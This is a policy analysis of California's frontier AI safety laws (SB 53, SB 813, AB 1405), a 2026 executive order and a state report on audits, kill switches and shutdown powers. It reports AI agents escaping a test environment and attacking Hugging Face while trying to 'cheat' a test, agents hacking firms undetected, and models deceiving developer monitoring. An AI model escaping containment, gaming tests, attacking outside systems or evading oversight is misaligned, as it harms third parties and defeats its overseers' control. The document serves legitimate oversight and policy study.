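SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the full protocol, but SB 53 has no such clause. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

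### Which losses of control count

Frontier developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and the definition is strict. It has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
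- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.

Deception counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not occur in a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and tampers with a factory robot, which then injures a worker, the developer has to report it. If the agent escapes and steals data from another company's computers, but nobody is hurt, the third part does not apply, and the second probably does not either unless the damage reaches $1 billion. That leaves the fourth part, which depends on whether the agent deceived its own developer. Deceiving the victim or openly ignoring the developer's limits is not enough.

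The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception. A developer might still have to report a model that unexpectedly tricked the monitoring system during a test of its hacking skills, if the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including some in which no one had been hurt. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery and has them report to Cal OES instead. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

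Two weeks is enough time to investigate before writing a report, and it addresses Anthropic's complaint that 72 hours was too short. The narrow definition is harder to defend. The expert group wanted incident reports because they would reveal problems nobody had foreseen. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, and developers can often learn the same lessons from them, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of them. The act encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold, but it doesn't similarly encourage them to report near misses with frontier models.

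Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state can pass them to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish yearly anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

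SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice something dangerous but legal, and has much less protection when reporting it.

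The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, much like the one SB 1047 would have required.

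### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and negligible for the largest developers, although a series of violations could cost more.

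SB 1047's largest fines were much higher, but they required harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's smaller fines are easier to use because the state can fine a large developer for not having a framework, even when nothing has gone wrong.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also does not mention damages for victims or court orders to make a developer comply, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

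### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down. A developer that includes a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it, but the framework does not have to address shutdown.

SB 53 also does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If a developer's tests suggested that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the law would require the developer to summarize that result in its transparency report. It would prevent the release only if the developer's own framework did.

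SB 53 does not require outside audits, although an earlier draft did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a July hearing, the draft would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own protocols. The results would have gone to the Attorney General. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the bill was weakened by technology industry lobbying. SB 53 kept CalCompute, again as a plan that depends on funding from the Legislature.

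### Compliance in 2026

The first public accusation came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 required companies only to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The dispute shows a difficulty with holding companies to rules they wrote themselves, since vague commitments are harder to break.

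In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

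*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 15 November 2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but poor safeguards violate it only if the developer's framework promised better ones.

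### SB 813 and independent verification organizations

California lawmakers had tried several times to require audits of AI systems before the state passed any law about who should carry them out. The Assembly committee's July analysis listed audit requirements proposed in SB 53 and in bills on companion chatbots, health care and automated decisions, and found that none of these requirements had become law. Business groups had argued that there were hardly any qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards for their work. The committee's staff thought the main obstacle was this lack of a framework rather than a lack of interest in audits.

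SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, addresses part of that problem. It requires GovOps to designate independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. GovOps must decide what applicants have to submit, what qualifies them and when they should lose their designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

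CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill changed greatly in the Legislature. At first, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Later versions dropped this and would have created a state commission on AI safety, which the final version replaced with GovOps. A court may now treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant to a lawsuit, but not as conclusive.

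Under its final text, SB 813 does not require anyone to engage a verification organization or have a compliance audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, called the framework voluntary and said it enacted one of the expert group's main recommendations. The law only partly does so, because the experts were also concerned about researchers whom developers do not pay and may not want, and SB 813 gives those researchers neither access to models nor protection from a ban.

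The organizations must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. They describe their methods, funding and governance, but the law does not make them disclose what they found in any particular model. A developer with a bad assessment could therefore keep it private, unless another duty, such as SB 53's transparency report, required disclosure.

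### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates a wider group of auditors. It covers anyone who checks, for someone else, the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with GovOps, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Like SB 813, the bill does not require developers to have an audit.

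Auditors may not evaluate systems they helped build, and they may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. Anyone who worked for the company on the subject of an audit in the previous 12 months cannot take part. Auditors also cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterward, which would have done more to stop them from going easy on a future employer.

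An auditor's report must describe any deficiencies and anything the auditor could not examine, including evidence the company did not provide. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's rules. GovOps can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer a case to the Attorney General.

One argument for building this system before requiring anyone to use it is that an unqualified or dependent auditor could give false reassurance. But auditors may be slow to invest in staff and methods if they do not know whether developers will hire them. Illinois required audits from the start. Its frontier AI law resembles SB 53 but makes large developers hire outside auditors every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted frontier AI laws: California, New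 York and Illinois.

SB 813 gave GovOps until 1 January 2028 to establish requirements and criteria, but set no date for designating the first organization. AB 1405 gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, two years later than an earlier version of the bill had proposed. Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom ordered GovOps to move faster.

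## What the September 2026 executive order does

Executive Order N-9-26 contained three numbered instructions, all to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). GovOps had to publish criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027, begin running the registry of AI auditors by 1 December 2027, and send Newsom recommendations on the state's AI safety laws by 16 November 2026. The 2027 deadlines speed up work that SB 813 and AB 1405 already required. The recommendations were a new task and had to address proposals including a kill switch for frontier models.

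### Why Newsom acted in September

The order followed a summer of alarming news about AI agents. Experimental OpenAI models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to "cheat" on a cybersecurity test, according to Wright (2026) in CNN's *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*. Weeks later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and Amodei then called publicly for slower development. In the order's opening paragraphs, which give its reasons, Newsom also mentioned apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He did not expect Washington to act, and blamed "a failure of leadership" by President Trump and congressional leaders. Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy",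 according to Kuang. As a likely presidential candidate in 2028, Newsom also had a political reason to contrast himself with Washington.

Newsom did not mention SB 1047 or his veto in the order, but he partly answered his own 2024 objections in its recitals. He had opened the veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and warned that the bill might hold them back. In the order he repeated the figure and claimed that the state's recent laws prove innovation and growth to be "fully compatible with common sense regulations". The industry's success under those laws is weak evidence for stricter ones. SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months and mainly requires disclosure, so it shows little about how companies would cope with compulsory audits or a shutdown duty.

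The recitals also describe the 2025 expert report as "empirical, science-based analysis", which is close to what Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. But he already had that report when he signed SB 53, which does not require a kill switch or outside audits, so the incidents of 2026 and the public alarm about them explain his change of position better than the report does.

### Earlier deadlines for the auditing laws

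The order sets a deadline for the verification criteria eight months earlier than SB 813 does, and a deadline for the auditor registry 13 months earlier than AB 1405 does. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Newsom sets November 16 deadline to study frontier AI kill switch*, the order names neither bill. The order describes the work on verification organizations, but for the registry it gives only a Government Code section number, so readers have to look up the statute to learn what GovOps must do.

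Newsom could order his own agency to move faster, but he could not change when the statutes bind other people. AB 1405 does not require auditors to register until January 2029, even if the registry opens early. Neither the order nor SB 813 sets a date for designating the first verification organization, so GovOps could meet the May deadline by posting its criteria and application procedures and still have no approved organization months later.

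That gap matters because the onsite audits, the document checks and the kill switch proposal all rely on verification organizations. If the Legislature made those proposals law early in 2027, developers might have nobody qualified to carry out the checks. Bringing the SB 813 deadline forward shortens any such delay, which may be the order's most useful effect.

### The proposals GovOps had to study

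Newsom gave GovOps 59 days to advise him on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending state AI safety laws. The agency had to consult national experts and Cal OES, and to cover at least four proposals.

Newsom did not ask GovOps to estimate what the changes would cost developers or how they would affect innovation, although that had been a main concern of his in 2024. GovOps could still consider those effects.

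#### Auditors inside the labs

GovOps had to consider requiring every large frontier developer to host a verification organization in its labs for periodic audits and evaluations. SB 53 defines large developers by revenue, so a startup with an equally powerful model but little revenue would be exempt.

SB 1047 would have required an audit every year, but it did not require auditors to be based at the company. An auditor based there is more likely to notice a problem between formal audits, such as an agent that has been attacking outside systems for weeks. But auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticize them, especially if the company pays for the audit, as SB 813 allows. The order does not specify which systems and records the auditors could see, or whether they could stop a test they thought was dangerous.

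#### Verified safety documents

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order directed GovOps to consider requiring independent verification of these documents, under standards that a verification organization had "determined to be adequate".

Verification could mean checking only whether a document is true, for example whether the company really ran the tests it described, or it could also mean judging whether those tests were good enough. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety framework, so a company that honestly described poor precautions would pass a check for accuracy alone. Judging adequacy would go well beyond current law and give private organizations much of the power to decide what counts as safe. If developers could choose their auditor, an organization with lenient standards might attract more customers, unless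 GovOps was willing to withdraw its designation.

The order refers to documents that companies must "file", but under SB 53 they publish most of these and send the state only confidential summaries about internal use. Newsom did not specify whether outsiders should verify those summaries too. Outside verification may matter more for the summaries, because the public cannot read them and catch mistakes.

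#### The kill switch

GovOps had to consider requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization continually checking that it worked. Newsom put "kill switch" in quotation marks and did not define it. Rijo wrote that this left open what the switch would shut down, who would hold it, and whether it would apply to a model's weights, the online service through which customers reach the model, or copies running inside customers' own systems.

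SB 1047 had settled most of these points in its definition of full shutdown, and it left the developer in control of the switch. The 2026 wording would be consistent with that arrangement, but also with a switch that a state official could order a company to use.

In *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, Kay (2026) reported for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. A company can cut off a model on its own servers but not downloaded or stolen copies, so feasibility depends on which copies the switch has to reach.

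Ongoing outside checks would have gone further than SB 1047, whose yearly audit covered shutdown along with a developer's other duties. They would also be awkward to carry out, because the most convincing test of a kill switch is to use it, which interrupts a service people rely on. A test on a few isolated machines is safer but gives weaker evidence that the company could stop every copy in an emergency.

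#### A wider definition of reportable incidents

SB 53 lists loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The order required GovOps to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large frontier developers had recently reported.

Newsom was more specific about the definition than about the other proposals. A new definition would have to cover the summer's attacks to do what he had asked, whereas GovOps could have answered his question about a kill switch by calling it unworkable. Changing the definition would also be comparatively easy. Cal OES already receives incident reports under SB 53, so the Legislature could widen the definition without waiting for any verification organization.

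It is hard to decide where the range of reportable incidents ends. An agent that breaks into another company's servers would clearly belong in it, but one that briefly reaches the internet from a test environment and does nothing there is a closer case. Reporting every such event could overwhelm Cal OES with minor cases, but a high threshold would leave out near misses that might warn of something worse.

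### What the order does not do

The order does not require AI companies to do anything, so it sets no penalties. It left the legal duties of OpenAI and Anthropic unchanged, and both could still train and release models without a kill switch or an onsite auditor.

Under a closing paragraph, the order creates no rights "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies and employees, or any other person. A company attacked by an AI agent could not sue the agent's developer for ignoring the order. A safety group also could not use the order to make GovOps meet the May deadline, although it might be able to invoke SB 813 if the agency missed that statute's later deadline.

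In a subheading, Rijo described the order as having "no legal force". That is true for AI companies but too sweeping for the state, because GovOps answers to the governor and had to carry out his instructions. The governor could discipline or replace officials who failed to do so.

Newsom wrote in the order's recitals that California must maintain economic opportunity, including by exploring ways to share AI's economic benefits with workers in affected industries. He did not assign that work to any agency.

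### The press release and the headlines

The governor's office made the order sound more decisive than it was. Its press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), said the order "advances the creation of an 'AI kill switch.'" The claim is defensible, because studying whether to require a kill switch can be a step toward creating one, but it obscures the possibility that GovOps would advise against a kill switch or that the Legislature would refuse to require one. The office used nearly the same phrase five days later in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

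The September 18 release also misdescribed one of the proposals. It listed "requiring independent third parties to write safety plans for frontier AI companies" among the ideas under consideration, but under the order, companies would keep writing their own plans and outsiders would verify them. The difference is important because an auditor that wrote a company's safety plan would later be checking its own work. The release described the proposal correctly further down.

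The release named the Hugging Face attack as an example of the loss-of-control incidents that Newsom wanted developers to report, but the order does not name any incident or company.

Some news coverage went further than the release. In *Governor Newsom signs executive order for AI 'kill switch' amid apocalyptic warnings*, published on a San Diego television station's website, Coffey (2026) wrongly reported that the order asked AI researchers to develop a kill switch. The Fox Business headline on Cirrone (2026), *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, could suggest that a mandate already existed, though the summary beneath it correctly described the switch as "proposed". The CalMatters headline about "new AI safety rules for state agencies" was also misleading, because the agencies were to recommend rules for AI companies, not follow new ones themselves.

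Other outlets were more careful. CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that the order did not require a shutoff yet. Wright wrote that Newsom would "consider" regulation, and Kay wrote that he would "look into" it. Even these accounts sometimes followed the release on smaller points. Wright, for instance, reported that an expert committee had to write the guidelines, but the order gave that job to GovOps and required only that it consult experts.

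### The special session

In a Politico interview published the day before he signed the order, Newsom suggested he might call a special session of the Legislature on AI. The November deadline for recommendations would have left several weeks for a session before his term ended.

Newsom was still undecided about calling a special session on 23 November, when he told the Sacramento Press Club: "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to taking part. A California governor can summon legislators without their leaders' agreement but cannot make them pass anything. Newsom said he wanted to do something "that actually would produce a result".

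AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a grassroots group's web page asking supporters to call their officials, still urged the governor to convene the Legislature before he left office in January. The group wanted legislators to pass the November recommendations and go further by immediately capping the use of AI to automate AI research.

Newsom had not called a session by 1 December, when he announced that he planned another executive order instead. He did not name the four lawmakers who had drafted bills, but Wolffe pointed to proposals from two state senators. Josh Becker, who switched to voting against SB 1047 in August 2024, has proposed a bill to pace AI development. McNerney has proposed safety standards and would make evaluations compulsory, which his earlier law, SB 813, does not do.

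### Whether the order will outlast Newsom

Only the recommendations are due before Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027. GovOps must post its criteria for verification organizations nearly four months after he leaves office, and the registry is due nearly eleven months after he leaves.

A California executive order stays in force after the governor who signed it leaves office, unless it reaches an expiry date written into it, a later governor rescinds or replaces it, or a change in the law overrides it. For example, in September 2018, four months before his term ended, Governor Jerry Brown ordered the state to aim for carbon neutrality by 2045. The order stayed in force under his successor, and the Legislature wrote the target into law in 2022.

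The AI order has no expiry date, so its 2027 deadlines will bind GovOps under Xavier Becerra unless he changes them. He could do that with a one-page order of his own, or he could let the agency miss them, since nobody outside the government can enforce them. The deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 are more secure because only the Legislature can change them.

Becerra seems unlikely to abandon the work. He has called the November recommendations "a starting point that I will build on", and Wolffe wrote that Becerra describes himself as closely aligned with Newsom's push for regulation. When an interviewer asked Newsom whether his planned December order was meant to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job of leading his own. Both orders will depend on Becerra for most of their effect, whatever Newsom's intention.

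### Reactions to the order

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the order as a way to begin a "much-needed dialogue" about AI but questioned its priorities. Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) argued in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* that the most immediate dangers were harms already happening, such as biased automated decisions about employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence".

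This criticism, like Fei-Fei Li's similar complaint about SB 1047, is correct about scope, because none of the four proposals deals with such harms. But "sci-fi scenarios" describes the order less well than it might have described the bill. AI agents had already attacked real companies by the time Newsom signed the order, and he wanted developers to report such attacks. The state can also regulate hiring software through other laws while it works on frontier models.

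The largest developers had moved toward some of Newsom's proposals before he made them. Amodei had asked for outside monitoring when he called for a slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to it, according to Kuang's article as republished by the Lost Coast Outpost. OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

These commitments make it easier to pass a law requiring audits, because the companies can hardly call something unworkable after promising to do it. Such a law would also serve the companies' interests by imposing the same costs on competitors that had made no such promise. But agreeing to outside monitoring in general is much easier than accepting a particular auditor with access to unreleased models. Neither promise covered a kill switch that someone else could operate.

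The main opposition to regulation came from the White House. Kuang reported that Trump wanted faster AI development because of competition from China and had rejected calls for new rules. He argues that a country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to one that does not. That is a reason to be careful about limits on training, and possibly about audits that delay a release. The argument is much weaker against incident reporting, which would take little of a developer's time and would not prevent any development.

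In his press release, Newsom called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework nationally, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". In the veto message, he had declined to wait for Congress but still relied on the federal AI Safety Institute for help with national security risks. By September 2026, he described federal action as "not forthcoming".

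## What the state's November 2026 report recommends

GovOps responded to Newsom's order with an 85-page report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which he released in Washington on 18 November 2026. The report recommended that California set minimum safety standards for AI developers, require outside testing, and gain the power to order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. It also recommended limits on using AI to build more capable AI, which neither SB 1047 nor the order had proposed.

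Four outside experts advised the agency:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who was the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems;
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
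- Rob Reich, a Stanford University professor and former senior adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that this panel drew up the recommendations. But according to the Governor of California's announcement, GovOps developed the report and consulted the panel and Cal OES. SB 813 already gives GovOps the job of choosing verification organizations, so GovOps was advising partly on its own future powers.

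### State safety standards

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks. GovOps wants the state to set a baseline for safety, security and transparency that refers to national and international standards.

Under the proposal, the state could, for example, require developers to cut off internet access whenever they test a model's hacking skills. Skipping this precaution would then be a violation in itself, and an outside verifier would check that developers complied. At present, skipping it violates SB 53 only if the developer's own framework promised it.

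State standards would also fix a problem in the order, which left verification organizations to decide which standards were adequate. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the combination of minimum government standards and independent compliance checks. Its comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements that the governor's office selected, so the collection doesn't show how critics see the plan.

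The standards could fall behind the technology, as Newsom feared SB 1047 would. An agency can revise a regulation faster than the Legislature can amend a statute, but California agencies must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment, and the full rulemaking process often takes much longer. Relying on international standards would save the state some work, but only if the organizations that write them move quickly.

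It is less clear which companies would have to comply. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, read literally, would include a two-person startup. AVERI's comment suggests a narrower target, since it endorsed the report's view that a company investing heavily in AI research and development should count as a large frontier developer regardless of revenue. That would close SB 53's gap for well-funded startups with few sales, but it would not address Newsom's 2024 objection about small, specialized models, because a company can build one without spending much.

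### Licensed verification organizations

SB 813 left the use of independent verification organizations voluntary. GovOps now recommends requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license the organizations and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or technical expertise.

Testing during training could catch problems that a yearly audit would miss. Developers save intermediate versions of a model as they train it, and an evaluator could test these for dangerous abilities before the company connected the finished model to its own systems. After release, the evaluator could test the model again when the company gave it new tools or when users found a way around its safeguards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, described the proposal as "mandatory embedded evaluators".

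Embedded evaluators still need an incentive to be frank. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. According to Johnson's article, republished by the Lost Coast Outpost (2026), the report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them, which might ease that pressure.

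Some evidence from another industry suggests that this works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected factories and assigned them pollution auditors paid from a central fund. Other factories kept choosing and paying their own. The assigned auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. The researchers also rechecked a sample of the assigned auditors' readings, so assignment alone may not explain the improvement. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than smokestack readings, because two competent evaluators can disagree about what a test result means.

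Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the GovOps report explicitly leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Bullock found this encouraging, but that decision is probably the most important one in the scheme. If developers can choose among licensed organizations, the state will have to rely on the threat of revoking a license to keep standards up, and with only a few organizations available, it may hesitate to revoke one.

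The report also proposes funding CalCompute, the planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge might not raise much. At a rate of 10 percent, for example, developers would have to pay auditors $75 million a year for it to cover the $7.5 million a year that the state once expected to spend on staff and consultants. The surcharge would also raise the price of the audits that the state wants companies to have.

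### Incident reports and whistleblowers

GovOps recommends expanding safety incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours, which Anthropic considered too short in 2024.

A company can meet a 48-hour deadline more easily if its first report only has to describe what it knows so far. It could send the results of its investigation later, so the state would also receive fewer hurried guesses about causes. Otherwise, lawyers may advise the company to delay deciding that it has "discovered" an incident.

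The earlier deadline matters more if the state gains emergency powers, because officials can hardly order a shutdown if they learn of the danger two weeks later. Even 48 hours is slow, since an AI agent can attack many computers in an afternoon. SB 53's separate 24-hour rule applies only when the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The number of incidents reported to the state will depend on how a bill defines them. A company might have to report every unauthorized connection to the internet, or only those that affected someone else's computers. Bullock thought the proposal was close to what he would have recommended, but said a lot depends on details in the text of the legislation.

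The report recommends extending existing whistleblower protections to former employees and to contractors, whom SB 1047 would also have covered. This would help a contract tester who found a dangerous flaw, but it would not by itself help a company's own engineers outside the safety team.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps create a more capable successor, which then helps create the next one. An AI model might write the code for an experiment, run it, study the results and choose the next experiment. If the resulting model does this work better, each round could take less time than the one before. People would then have less time to test each model, and a flaw that one model introduced into its successor could persist unnoticed.

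The report recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and that the state have the authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Bullock described this as "banning" it, but the governor's announcement refers only to a power to cap its development and use. Depending on where officials set the cap, it could stop the practice or affect nobody.

A cap needs a definition of what it limits. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Under that definition, a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step, even without understanding it. A definition that covered all use of AI in AI research would be much harder to avoid, but it would also restrict programmers who use coding assistants and researchers who use AI to look for safety problems.

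Disclosure is easier to justify at this stage because the state does not yet know how much of its computing each company uses for automated research, and so has little basis for choosing a number. Verified figures from several companies would show how quickly this use was growing. AVERI agreed with the report that monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement should be the verification organizations' first priority.

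The argument for a cap is that disclosure might come too late to prevent harm. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that industry leaders, including Anthropic, had warned that people could lose control of AI through this process. However, companies beyond the reach of one state's cap could continue at full speed. If they were less careful than California's developers, the cap might slow the safer part of the industry.

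### How an emergency shutdown would work

Under the shutdown proposal, developers of large AI systems would have to prepare a plan for containing their models, submit it to outside verification, and demonstrate that they could shut the models down. State officials would also gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The company's engineers would carry out the order.

A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required only disclosure on this point, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

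#### What would trigger an order

Johnson describes in two ways when officials could use the shutdown power. He writes that they could shut down systems "they deem dangerous", and also that the power would apply when companies refuse to act to contain systems that go awry. Under the first description, officials could act before anything had gone wrong, but under the second they would have to wait until a company had refused to contain its system.

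Allowing an order only after the developer refuses is sensible in most cases, because the developer knows its systems best and usually has its own reasons to stop an attack. But this condition does not cover a company that is trying and failing to contain a model, or one that has not noticed the problem. A bill could cover both by allowing an order when the developer has not contained the danger within a stated time, whatever the reason.

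Woodside noted that the report also calls for authority to require corrective action, so the state might not always need a complete shutdown. Officials could tell a company to disconnect an agent from the internet, withdraw one feature, or replace a new model with its predecessor. These steps would disrupt users much less than a shutdown would.

#### Who would decide

Johnson refers to "state officials", and a bill would have to specify which ones. Cal OES is an obvious candidate, because it already receives incident reports under SB 53 and coordinates the state's response to disasters. It would need staff who could judge within hours whether a company's account of an incident was credible. The embedded evaluators could help, which is another reason to make them independent of the company.

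A governor may already have some of this power. The California Emergency Services Act includes cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, during which the governor can commandeer private property. Nobody has tested whether that authority extends to ordering a company to switch off an AI model. A specific statute would remove the doubt and let the state deal with one dangerous model without declaring a general emergency.

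#### What an order could reach

A state order would have the same limit as SB 1047's shutdown duty, because the developer could not stop downloaded or stolen copies. The developer could stop the model on its own servers, and probably on those of cloud companies that sell access to it under contract.

Some of the damage might also continue after the model is shut down. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network and installs ordinary malicious software. Once the developer shuts the model down, the agent can make no more decisions, but the software can keep copying files or damaging machines until the victim finds and removes it.

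If state officials did not trust a developer to obey an order to shut down, they could not quickly cut off its electricity instead, for reasons discussed in a Brown University paper of October 2026. Some of the obstacles are clear from how data centers work. They have batteries and generators for when the grid fails, and many serve other customers, whose services would stop too. A large developer also runs its models in several places, some of them outside California, where the state has no authority over the electricity supply. The state would therefore have to depend on the developer's own shutdown procedure, which is why it matters that the developer has demonstrated it beforehand.

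A federal action in June 2026 took two AI models offline for 18 days, which makes it harder to argue that shutdowns are technically impossible. But access to a service is the easiest thing to interrupt, and the episode provides little evidence about whether copies outside a developer's control could be shut down. An 18-day interruption would also be long enough to harm businesses that had built products on the models, so a state law would need rules for ending a shutdown as well as starting one.

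#### Courts and civil liberties

A company that receives a shutdown order could lose large sums within days, so it will want a judge to review the order. A review before the shutdown would best protect against a mistake, but even a quick hearing might take longer than the emergency allows.

Courts have let officials act before holding a hearing in comparable cases. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let officials immediately halt surface mining that endangered the public, partly because mine operators could get a prompt hearing after the order. A California shutdown law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it guaranteed a hearing within days and made any shutdown order expire unless a judge extended it.

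The civil-liberties objection is that people rely on the model to write, look for information and criticize those in power, and a shutdown would take it away from all of them because of what one copy had done. An official might also use the shutdown power without issuing an order. If a chatbot gave embarrassing answers about a governor before an election, a hint that the state was looking into its safety might be enough to make the company change those answers.

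California has dealt with a similar problem before. In 2011 BART, the Bay Area's transit agency, cut off cell phone service in some of its San Francisco stations to disrupt a protest. Two years later, the Legislature required officials to get a court order before interrupting communications service. In an extreme emergency they can act first, but they must apply to a court soon afterward. A law on AI shutdowns could work the same way. It could also limit the power to physical danger and attacks on computer systems, exclude harm that comes only from the opinions a model expresses, and require officials to publish their reasons.

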